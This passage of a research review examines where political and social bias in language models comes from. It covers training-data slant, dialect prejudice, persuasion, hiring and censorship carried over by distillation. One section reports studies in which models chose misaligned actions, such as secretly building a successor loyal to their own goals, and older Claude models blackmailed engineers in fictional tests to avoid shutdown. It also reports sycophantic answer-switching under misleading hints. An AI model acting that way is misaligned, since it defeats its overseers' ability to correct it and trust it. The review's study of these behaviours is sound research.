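Users may see Qwen take China's side less often than the 18 times out of 19 that its score of +2.91 implies. When Bladon and Bent let the model explain itself before choosing, it picked China only about half the time, because it usually chose whichever country came second. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, but by 0.84 instead of 2.91. Telling the model to be neutral cut the original preference by about 56 per cent when it was asked which country had acted more justifiably, but by only about 36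 per cent when it was asked which had acted less justifiably.

Bladon and Bent concede that a neutral score could mean that a base model has no preference, or that it has one which a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. They argue that the contrast between Qwen's base and chat models is real, because the test clearly works on the chat model and the base model answered with a letter almost every time. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out the mixture of voices described earlier, in which a base model holds opposite leanings that cancel out until post-training favours one of them. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training created the preference or revealed an existing one.

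### Political text in the training data

The evidence that the data is responsible is stronger in domestic politics, where researchers have examined the training text itself. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the training data for three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table shows the number of left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

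| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | End of pretraining | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3's example answers | Post-training | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3's preference data | Post-training | 4.5 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because the sorting missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. Political documents of either kind made up an average of only 5.4 per cent of the pretraining text and about half that share of the post-training text.

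Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' positions. They measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and the instructions. The correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data averaged 0.88. For Olmo's base model it was already 0.92, and it rose only slightly after post-training. They conclude that pretraining had established the match.

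A correlation across only eight issues is limited evidence, especially here, because the pretraining collections correlated even more closely with one another, at 0.96 on average. Olmo's answers would therefore probably match Falcon's corpus, which Olmo never trained on, nearly as well as its own. Anything else that makes models mildly progressive would produce the same match. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and could have been due to chance. Ceron and colleagues state that they haven't shown cause and effect.

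Their figures also suggest that "the data or the developer" is a poor way to divide the question. Example answers and ratings are both data, and the most lopsided text in the table is in the example answers, which the developer selected for post-training. If a chat model leans further left than its base model, the reason could be a policy, the raters' taste or example answers that nobody checked for politics.

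A left-leaning corpus also gives only partial support to the wider argument that training data carry existing power into models. It is relevant to whether models take on the slant of their text, but the documents that tilt it left are often about minority rights, affordable housing or renewable energy, which aren't obviously the causes of the powerful.

### Which results really conflict

Bladon and Bent say that bias originates in post-training, while Ceron and colleagues find the same pattern of opinions in most base models. They do disagree, but less than the titles suggest. Both found weak preferences in base models and usually stronger ones in finished models. They differ over whether the weak preferences are meaningful. Bladon and Bent made base models answer questions about disputes between states with a single letter, whereas Ceron and colleagues averaged thousands of answers about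 domestic policy, which can detect a much weaker lean. No model appears in both studies. A model could well get its views on welfare from the corpus and its views on China from post-training.

The older study found that OpenAI's davinci fitted liberals and conservatives equally well, but that its successor, trained with human feedback, didn't. This is closer to Bladon and Bent's result. The older study also concerned domestic politics, so the subject can't fully explain the disagreement.

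Most of the other contradictions arise because the studies measured different things. Pan and Xu measured refusals and found that the developer's country mattered far more than the language of the question. Yang and colleagues counted slanted descriptions and found that language mattered about as much as the developer, or more. Both findings can be true because a company can impose a refusal in every language, while official wording is concentrated in the languages the state writes in. Baichuan's results show how poorly one measure can predict another. Its model refused more of Pan and Xu's questions than any other model did, but its chat model was close to neutral when Bladon and Bent made it choose between countries.

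News coverage has sometimes conflated these results. The Associated Press story *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) and Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026) both present the Oversight Board's study alongside the *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues. But the Board asked its questions only in English, mostly counted refusals and didn't examine training data. Its results don't confirm that state media affects American models, and they would hold even if state media had no effect.

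Present evidence suggests that stock refusals come mainly from developers, either because a law requires them or because a company is being careful. When models from several countries show the same difference in tone between two languages, the difference comes more from the training text. The main evidence for this is the Llama experiment with scripted news, which changed the text and kept the post-training fixed. Nobody has done the reverse with a commercial model, giving one base model two different kinds of political post-training and comparing the answers.

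Developers could answer part of the question without experiments by publishing their rules on political requests and their base models' answers. When Osmonbekov asked the American companies about the findings, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't reply.

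## Whether later training removes what earlier training put in

The third premise is that post-training doesn't remove a slant left by earlier training. Bladon and Bent compared base and chat models and showed that post-training can greatly change a model's preferences. However, a large change in the model's answers doesn't prove that the original effect is gone.

Suppose a base model has learned from its training text to associate speakers of a dialect with bad traits. After post-training, it might still insult them whenever a user asks about them. It might praise them when asked but give a lower mark to a job application written in the dialect. Or it might treat everyone equally in every test, while researchers can still find the association in the numbers inside it.

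An effect of pretraining could persist in a model's ordinary answers, in a bias that shows only indirectly, or inside the model, and each form of persistence needs different evidence. To show that an effect survives in ordinary answers, researchers have to pretrain models on different data, give them identical post-training and compare the answers. To show that an indirect bias survives, they need a test that never names the group concerned, run before and after post-training. To show that something remains inside a model, they have to measure its internal activity and find some sign that this activity can affect the output.

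### Ordinary answers

The best experiment on ordinary answers concerns text about AI itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only what the corpus contained about AI. One corpus was ordinary web text, and another had most documents that discussed AI removed. They added invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, to the other two corpora until the additions made up about 1 per cent of each. AI systems behaved badly in one set of invented documents and well in the other.

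The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning it went against what the AI's developers wanted, such as secretly building a successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows the percentage of the time each base model chose the misaligned action. The invented documents covered the same situations as some of the questions, so the last column is the fairer test.

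| Text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Added good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, even with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with added documents showing good behaviour. Identical post-training had still left a gap of 25 percentage points. These figures come from questions that the documents covered, so part of the gap may come from the model's memory of very similar stories.

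The model trained on added stories of bad behaviour was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But when they added the stories only late in pretraining, some models stayed worse after post-training.

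Political and social slant may respond differently to later training, for two reasons. The invented documents described how AI assistants act, and post-training teaches a model to act as one, whereas text about Taiwan or a dialect doesn't describe the assistant at all. The post-training also hardly addressed the behaviour in the test, since its safety examples dealt mostly with dangerous or abusive requests from users rather than deceit by the AI. Developers do train commercial models to be even-handed on well-known disputes such as abortion in America, so a slant on those subjects would have to survive more direct training against it.

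The result should therefore apply best to subjects and languages that post-training covers least. A model may get thousands of examples of how to discuss American elections in English and none of how to discuss Turkmenistan's government in Turkmen. The closest direct evidence on politics comes from Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted Chinese news. The Llama models still differed after identical instruction training, but they differed less when that training was in Chinese.

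Two pieces of Anthropic research also suggest that how much post-training changes a model depends on what it contains and what came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and the usual training on good conduct. In this stage, they trained models on documents discussing their "model spec", a statement of how a developer wants its model to behave. Two models given the same conduct training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

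*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Training a model directly on cases like the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the people, not the model, faced the dilemmas. If the effects of political training are as narrow as those of training on test-like cases, teaching a model to give balanced answers on a list of known controversies may do little to improve its answers on other topics.

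### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Post-training can change how a model describes a group without changing how it treats the group's language. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this for African American Language in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with translations into standard English. Without mentioning race, they placed each version in a sentence like "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

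For each adjective *x*, the basic measure is the average over all pairs of

log [*P*(*x* | dialect tweet) / *P*(*x* | standard tweet)].

A score of zero means dialect makes no difference, and a score of 0.69 means the model assigns the adjective twice the probability after the dialect version. In a separate test, Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans. They then used human ratings, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), to measure how favourable each model's top adjectives were.

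| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Tweets in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback and GPT-3 without it. GPT-3.5's direct answers were much more favourable than GPT-3's, while the small change for the tweets could easily be due to chance. The comparison used nine prompts for each model, so it could have missed a modest improvement, and the two models also differ in ways other than feedback.

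Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers knew about open racism and trained against it, but that the usual feedback data contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. If they are right, the hidden prejudice remained because nobody had tried to remove it, not because it resisted training. Larger models also showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice.

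The prejudice also affected decisions. The researchers described imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The average conviction rate across the models tested was 68.7 per cent when the text was in the dialect and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English.

Newer models still have the dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When they rated the tweets separately, nearly all the differences favoured standard English, but most were small or moderate. When they rated both versions side by side, as an employer might compare two applicants, the differences mostly grew. For DeepSeek-V3, they grew by about half.

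Some of this may be a judgement about spelling. The largest differences were on "articulation", "incoherence" and "unsophistication", and an unprejudiced reader might mark down a tweet full of abbreviations on all three. The gaps on "determination" were close to zero when the models rated tweets separately. But the models also rated the dialect versions as less intelligent, which is harder to justify when both versions mean the same thing.

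Kondapally and colleagues found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse, at least in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contradicting the earlier study, in which direct questions did not reveal the models' prejudice. But the earlier study named a race rather than a dialect. Developers have trained models to speak well of African Americans, but they may have done little to change how models respond to the name of a dialect.

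*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. It tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Low German. The models associated dialect writers with words like "uneducated" and tended to recommend them for jobs that need less schooling. Germans generally consider dialect speakers friendly, but the models linked them with unfriendliness. Telling a model that a person writes in dialect increased the bias more than showing it a sample of the writing. Post-training seems to hide a prejudice only where developers have thought to look for it, and few have looked for prejudice against dialects such as Bavarian.

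None of these newer dialect studies tested a base model, so they show that finished models are biased but not that the bias survived post-training unchanged. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did compare Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When they asked the model whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guns, guilt and bad qualities, agreement fell from 49.6 per cent before post-training to 8.1 per cent after. But when they asked it to sort such words between "black" and "white" without mentioning race, the share of bad words it assigned to "black" rose from 64.1 per cent to 91.4 per cent. An unbiased model would assign half of them to "black".

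If post-training had simply left the association unchanged, the second figure would have stayed at 64 per cent. Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model treats "black" as a colour when the context is unclear, so it does not apply the caution it learned about race. They tested this on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, by replacing its internal activity for the two words with activity recorded from a sentence about race. The rate fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

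But if the model treats "black" as a colour, sorting it with "guilty" is weak evidence of prejudice against people, because English has many negative terms such as "black mark" and "blackmail". When the researchers used names like DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model assigned the bad words to the Black names only 38.5 per cent of the time. The base model's scores are also hard to interpret, since a model that doesn't follow instructions well will often score near 50 per cent.

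A larger audit of finished models gives mixed results. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts and concluded that models avoid stereotypes in obvious tests but repeat them in subtle ones. Some of its figures don't fit that conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9 per cent of direct questions about which group should receive authority or resources, but it chose the stereotyped option every time it answered. When it completed sentences, a subtler test, it followed the stereotype 57 per cent of the time.

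Their results on refusals are more convincing. Overall, the models refused 8.7 per cent of requests to match a caste to an insulting description, compared with 1.0 per cent for flattering descriptions. A model may refuse to say which caste is "polluted" but still say that the "pure" person is a Brahmin, which conveys much the same ranking.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a 2026 opinion paper, holds that alignment training reduces open bias but "does not appear to impact covert biases". That goes further than the evidence here allows, because the Llama result suggests that post-training can make a model's results on an indirect test much worse. Training aimed at the hidden bias can also reduce it, though unevenly. When Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the dialect version of each tweet the scores it had given the standard version, the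 gap narrowed for about half the traits and widened for others, including intelligence.

### Traces inside the model

A model's answers may be balanced while its internal activity still distinguishes one side's language from the other's. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers at each layer. Tam took these lists from the post-trained model as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell the parties apart. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier would correctly tell which was which about 93.5 per cent of the time.

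The classifier's weights define a direction through the space of possible lists. The partisan score of a text is

*s* = **h** · **w**,

where **h** is the model's list of numbers and **w** is that direction. Positive scores are Republican and negative ones Democratic. Tam then gave 84 unfinished sentences to both the base model and the post-trained one. Most were about politics, history or science, and a few were about things like cooking steak.

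The base model's scores covered a range of 1.753, while the post-trained model's covered about 0.4, less than a quarter as wide. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the organisation's own voice, while the post-trained model explained what the organisation was and listed its positions.

Tam also separated the internal activity into 32,768 features and identified five that seemed to represent partisan policy talk, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these became active in the base model, but none did in the post-trained model on any of the 84 sentences. When Tam artificially increased individual features, the base model's text became partisan, while the post-trained model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output but did not remove it.

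The evidence for the disconnection is stronger than the evidence that post-training left the structure intact. Tam derived the direction from the post-trained model alone and acknowledges that the base model's scores may not have a partisan meaning, so their wide range could partly reflect something else. Tam also applied one set of features to both models, which guaranteed finding the same directions in each. Pushing the models along a feature moved their scores by the same amount, but the formula would produce this result in any model.

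The classifier shows that the post-trained model can distinguish Republican from Democratic language. An assistant needs this knowledge to describe both parties fairly, and it would be a slant only if it made the answers favor one party. In earlier work that Tam builds on, pushing the post-trained model along the whole direction made it produce partisan text, so the knowledge can affect the output when somebody intervenes. Tam suspects that a long conversation revealing the user's politics could have a similar effect, but the 84 sentences don't test that.

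*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured bias at every stage of training, using more than 780 saved copies of models. It compared the probabilities that models gave to paired sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 per cent means no overall preference.

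In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, nearly all the rise in bias occurred in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. The bias score then changed little, even through post-training. Pairs whose stereotyped words appeared together more often in the corpus tended to get more stereotyped scores, which is some evidence that the bias came from the training text.

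The researchers next tested whether post-training changes how a model represents a stereotype. They scrambled the word for the group (such as "Italy"), which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored the original activity at one point in the network to see how much of the preference came back. Activity from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and vice versa. In the three small models tested this way, the base and post-trained versions evidently represent stereotypes in almost the same form.

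This is stronger evidence of survival than Tam's because it includes measurements from both stages. But we can infer less from it about what users see, because the score depends on which of two prewritten sentences is more probable, and an assistant might never write either. Yahia and colleagues also wanted to use a question-answering test, but the early copies often couldn't produce a valid answer.

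They conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining. Their comparison of 25 data mixtures suggests that this could be hard. Leaving Reddit out of one corpus brought gender bias closer to neutral on both of their tests, but racial bias rose on one and fell on the other. The same quality filter increased bias in one corpus and reduced it in another. But nobody had designed these mixtures to reduce bias, so a deliberate attempt might do better.

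### What post-training adds

Most users see only a model's answers, and post-training changes those greatly. A partisan direction inside the model may harm nobody if it never affects what the model writes, just as an editor who knows every party's slogans can still run a fair newspaper. A hidden trace matters to the wider argument about power only if something makes it show up in the answers.

Further training might undo a developer's corrections. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ji and others, which found that models given more training tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. A company that adapts an open model to its own business could therefore weaken the developer's corrections without meaning to. Dialect bias, which indirect tests can reveal, is the more immediate worry, because employers and schools already use software for tasks where it would show.

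Post-training may also have introduced a fault found in a finished model. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how easily a misleading hint makes a model abandon a correct answer. Some prompts included a remark such as "I think the answer is C", and others contained false examples or irrelevant arguments. The table shows how many correct answers each model changed to the wrong answer the hint suggested.

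| Model family | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five model families, post-training made a rare fault common. The internal signal of giving in to a hint was also much weaker in the base models of those four families. Qwen is the exception. Its developers had used earlier assistants to select and write some of its pretraining text, so its base model may have picked up an assistant's habits.

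Giving in to hints isn't a social prejudice, but the result is a reason to be cautious about evidence from inside a model. A researcher who examined only the post-trained Llama would find a clear trace of this weakness and might wrongly blame the corpus. The same could happen with a dialect bias, since reward models can score a dialect lower on their own.

Nearly all the experiments that compare models before and after post-training used small models. Tam's model has 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Yahia and colleagues scored has 13 billion. Their work on internal activity used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The Llama 3 70B comparison is the main exception. Outsiders can test commercial models only in their finished form, because the companies don't release the base versions.

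It's unclear how scale would change the results. Large companies do far more post-training than Tice and colleagues did, including kinds they left out, and this might erase more of what pretraining put in. But a bigger model also learns more from its corpus, and in the 2024 dialect study the hidden prejudice grew with model size.

### Knowledge that was never there

Post-training can suppress a habit learned in earlier training by making other answers more likely, but a gap left by that training persists if the model has no way of producing the missing answer.

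Under the earlier formula, preference training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), so the result depends on how probable the answer was before training. Suppose raters score the true account of a massacre 0.5 higher than the official one, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the true account by e⁵, or about 148. This raises its probability from 30 per cent to 98 per cent, but if censorship had left it at one in a million, it would rise only to about one in 6,700.

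The real outcome would probably be worse, because raters usually compare answers the model has written, and an answer with a probability of one in a million would almost never be among them. The raters might choose between two versions of the official account and reward the better-written one.

Example answers can supply missing facts, but only if someone knows they are missing and writes them down. An example explaining who Liu Xiaobo was would correct the model that called him a Japanese scientist, but it wouldn't teach the model about the other political prisoners whose names the censors removed. A developer could more easily train the model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the facts, which would prevent false answers but still leave the user uninformed.

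Post-training can more easily restore censored facts that survive in English text, because the model only has to learn to use them in Chinese. The hardest facts to restore are local ones that people recorded only in the censored language, or in a small language that crawlers barely reached.

This difference also affects the case for filtering. Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI helped much less than adding examples of good behaviour, and they think this was because the filtered model knew too little about the situations in the test. They also cite studies in which models that saw toxic text in pretraining ended up safer after later training because they had learned to recognise it. If that holds generally, a developer can keep doubtful pages and later train the model not to imitate them. C4's word list removed more than a third of the documents in African American Language,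 and a developer who filters this way has no comparable method for restoring the dialect.

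## When a slanted model strengthens those already in power

The fourth premise is that slanted answers entrench those who already hold power, making them harder to displace or challenge. Researchers can measure bias from a model's output alone, by asking the same question in two languages or submitting the same application under two names. To detect entrenchment, they have to look at outcomes outside the model, such as who wins elections, who gets loans and who dares to protest, and estimate how these would have differed without the slant.

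A slanted model does not necessarily strengthen those in power. One that rates Bavarian writers as uneducated is biased, but it does not disadvantage Bavarians until an employer or a school relies on it. An accurate system can also strengthen a government. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) found that local unrest in China led governments to buy more facial-recognition software, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The software helped because it recognised faces, not because of any slant in its training data.

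A slanted language model could strengthen those already in power by changing what people believe, affecting who gets jobs and services, or passing its slant on to later models.

### Official wording without its source

Readers of Xinhua know that it is the Chinese government's news agency. When a model has learned Xinhua's wording in pretraining, the same claims reach users without the source being named. Waight and colleagues call this laundering because it makes a government's text look like objective information.

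Readers can correct for a source's bias when they know what the source is. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan, the political scientist Rory Truex says that Chinese readers of the *People's Daily* know it is pro-government and can correct for that. They may see no reason to do the same with a chatbot's answer.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives some idea of how much the source matters. In its experiment, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 people in the United States out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. It still fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured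 the party they opposed. A warning about a foreign government might work better or worse than one about a rival party.

Chatbots can change people's opinions when they are used to persuade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), short conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for immigration shifted attitudes by 0.363 scale points, and 0.206 points remained after five weeks. But slanted training data do not make a model try to persuade people, so two other experiments are more relevant.

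*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of 1968 student protests demanding courses on minority history. Some read Wikipedia's account, some read one that GPT-4o wrote without political instructions, and others read one that GPT-4o wrote from a liberal or conservative viewpoint. All the summaries were factually accurate.

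For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The table shows how far opinions moved in the direction of each slant.

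| What people read or discussed | Study | Shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | Velez and colleagues | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o's history, no political instructions | Shu and colleagues | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o's history, conservative version | Shu and colleagues | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o's history, liberal version | Shu and colleagues | 0.28 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | Velez and colleagues | 0.36 |

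Without political instructions, GPT-4o moved readers' average opinion from 3.47 to 3.57 on a five-point scale, where 5 is extremely liberal. This is the best evidence here that a slant nobody asked for can influence readers, but Shu and colleagues tested only two events and asked for opinions right after people read. The slant also favoured strikers and minority students over employers and universities, so it hardly helped those already in power.

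The covert arguments did so little partly because many users never saw them. Velez and colleagues chose a subject that comes up in conversations about work and money, and added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, but 40 per cent of the users they tried to persuade never saw basic income mentioned. The researchers estimate that the arguments moved those who did see them by only 0.07 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote, the covert campaign would have changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

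Unlike this covert campaign, a slant from training data doesn't require the model to steer the conversation, because the slant appears whenever a user asks about the subject. It may also affect hundreds of subjects for years, longer than any experiment has lasted. But people seldom ask about such subjects. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

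Governments care about what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid 14,779 British adults to talk to chatbots about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds weren't the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause.

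Rulers may have more to fear from sympathisers who start to act than from a small change in average opinion. If so, a chatbot's refusal to help with a petition could matter more than flattering wording about a president. Liu and colleagues add that refusals are harder to monitor than deleted posts, because only the user who asked sees them. The Oversight Board warns that models could be "further entrenching the restrictive speech norms of repressive regimes". The fear is reasonable, but the Board counted refusals and did not study whether they made any protest smaller. A user refused by one chatbot can still write a flyer unaided or try another chatbot.

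### Who gets the interview

Models also help decide who gets something scarce, such as a job interview, a loan or a place in a care programme. They can affect people in this way without persuading anyone, and those people may never see the model's output.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' apparent gender and race at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the score gaps. The models scored women higher than similar men, but scored Black men lower than similarly qualified applicants. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these gaps would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

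The larger danger is that many employers will use the same model, since a gap of that size might be no worse than the prejudice of human recruiters. Suppose ten employers each have their own recruiter, and each recruiter wrongly rejects 30 per cent of good candidates, independently of the others. Only about six good candidates in a million would be rejected by all ten (0.3 to the tenth power). If the employers instead share one model that has the same error rate and makes the same mistakes every time, all ten would reject the same 30 per cent. People shut out of work in this way then lack the experience that the next employer wants, so a biased score could become a lasting disadvantage.

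The bias sometimes works against the groups that already do best. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. The models then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 per cent. Post-training may have made models overcorrect for names, while the covert prejudice against dialect remains. Both teams ran simulations, so their results don't show how real employers would have used the scores.

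Errors in predicting who threatens a government can even weaken the government that relies on the predictions. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Truex, 2026) argues that any such system needs a cut-off for whom to flag. A low cut-off leads the police to punish harmless people, which creates resentment, while a high one causes them to miss real opponents. In one example, one person in a hundred is a dissident and the system wrongly flags another five to ten, so most of the people it flags are not dissidents.

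### Models that learn from models

Model output also ends up on the web, where developers collect it for the next corpus. The best-known study of what follows is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). Rare content is the first to go, and a simple case shows why:

1. A corpus of a million documents contains three about a massacre in a village.
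2. A model trained on it learns to produce such documents at the same rate, three in a million.
3. The model writes a million documents, which become the next corpus. On average three are about the massacre, but the number varies by chance, and there is a 5 per cent chance of none.
4. If there are none, the next model has nothing to learn from, and no later model can bring the subject back.

The chance that the massacre has disappeared is about 39 per cent after five rounds and 60 per cent after ten. A subject with 300,000 documents is in no danger of disappearing, because random variation barely changes its share.

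This happens even if the model copies the proportions perfectly on average. Systems that favour likely answers speed it up. At a temperature of 0.5, a view found in 10 per cent of the text falls to 1.2 per cent of the output after one round and to about one document in 6,600 after two.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the decline with a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, trained a copy on its output, and repeated this several times. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round of training, the output got only slightly worse.

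Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) built on that in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointing out that new text on the web usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. When they kept all the original data and added each model's output, the models did not collapse. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error keeps growing if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error if the data accumulate.

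This is a good reply to the prediction that models will degrade into nonsense, but it does less for minority views. Suppose half of every new corpus is original text, in which a minority view has a 10 per cent share, and the previous model wrote the other half at a temperature of 0.5. The view's share of the corpus settles at about 5 per cent, and only about 0.3 per cent of the model's answers express it. Keeping the original text also keeps its gaps, including everything the censors removed.

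No one can correct such losses until someone notices them. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that self-perpetuating bias is likely to be worse in autocracies, where fewer people can openly criticise it. Its author calls this a plausible claim, not a finding.

Developers also deliberately train models on other models' answers, which is called distillation and can pass on political restrictions. DeepSeek made one of its models by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own R1. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched both the original Llama and DeepSeek's version for subjects they would not discuss. On some subjects, DeepSeek's version skipped its usual reasoning and gave what seemed to be memorised answers in line with the Communist Party's position.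 The two models share the same American base, so the behaviour must have come from DeepSeek's further training.

R1 itself behaves in much the same way. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models treated as harmless. R1 gave no reasoning for any of them. It answered 97.3 per cent with stock praise or official positions and openly refused the other 2.7 per cent. It did this even when run on the researchers' own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot be the only cause. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions inside a model are copied along with it.

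DeepSeek chose which answers to use for distillation and could have included political ones on purpose, so none of this shows that restrictions spread that way by accident. Further training can remove the restrictions. Rager and colleagues found that a version the company Perplexity had retrained to discuss the forbidden subjects generally did so. But some of the Party-line refusals returned in a compressed copy, the kind many people run to save memory.

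### Two older arguments about power

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made an early case that language models can entrench the views of dominant groups. They argued that a huge corpus is not necessarily diverse, because the web over-represents these "hegemonic" views. A model trained on web text then fixes them in place while society changes, which they called "value-lock".

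Bender and colleagues used Black Lives Matter to show how a model can fall behind a social movement. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote new articles about police shootings and revised old ones. A model trained before those changes would keep describing the events in the old terms. Movements that the press ignored would hardly appear in the training data. Bender and colleagues expected the cost of retraining to stop developers from keeping their models up to date.

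The point about cost is much weaker now that companies release new models often and let them search the web. But each new corpus still contains decades of older writing. Four recent models placed countries' values accurately but tracked changes in those values poorly, which suggests that the underlying worry was justified.

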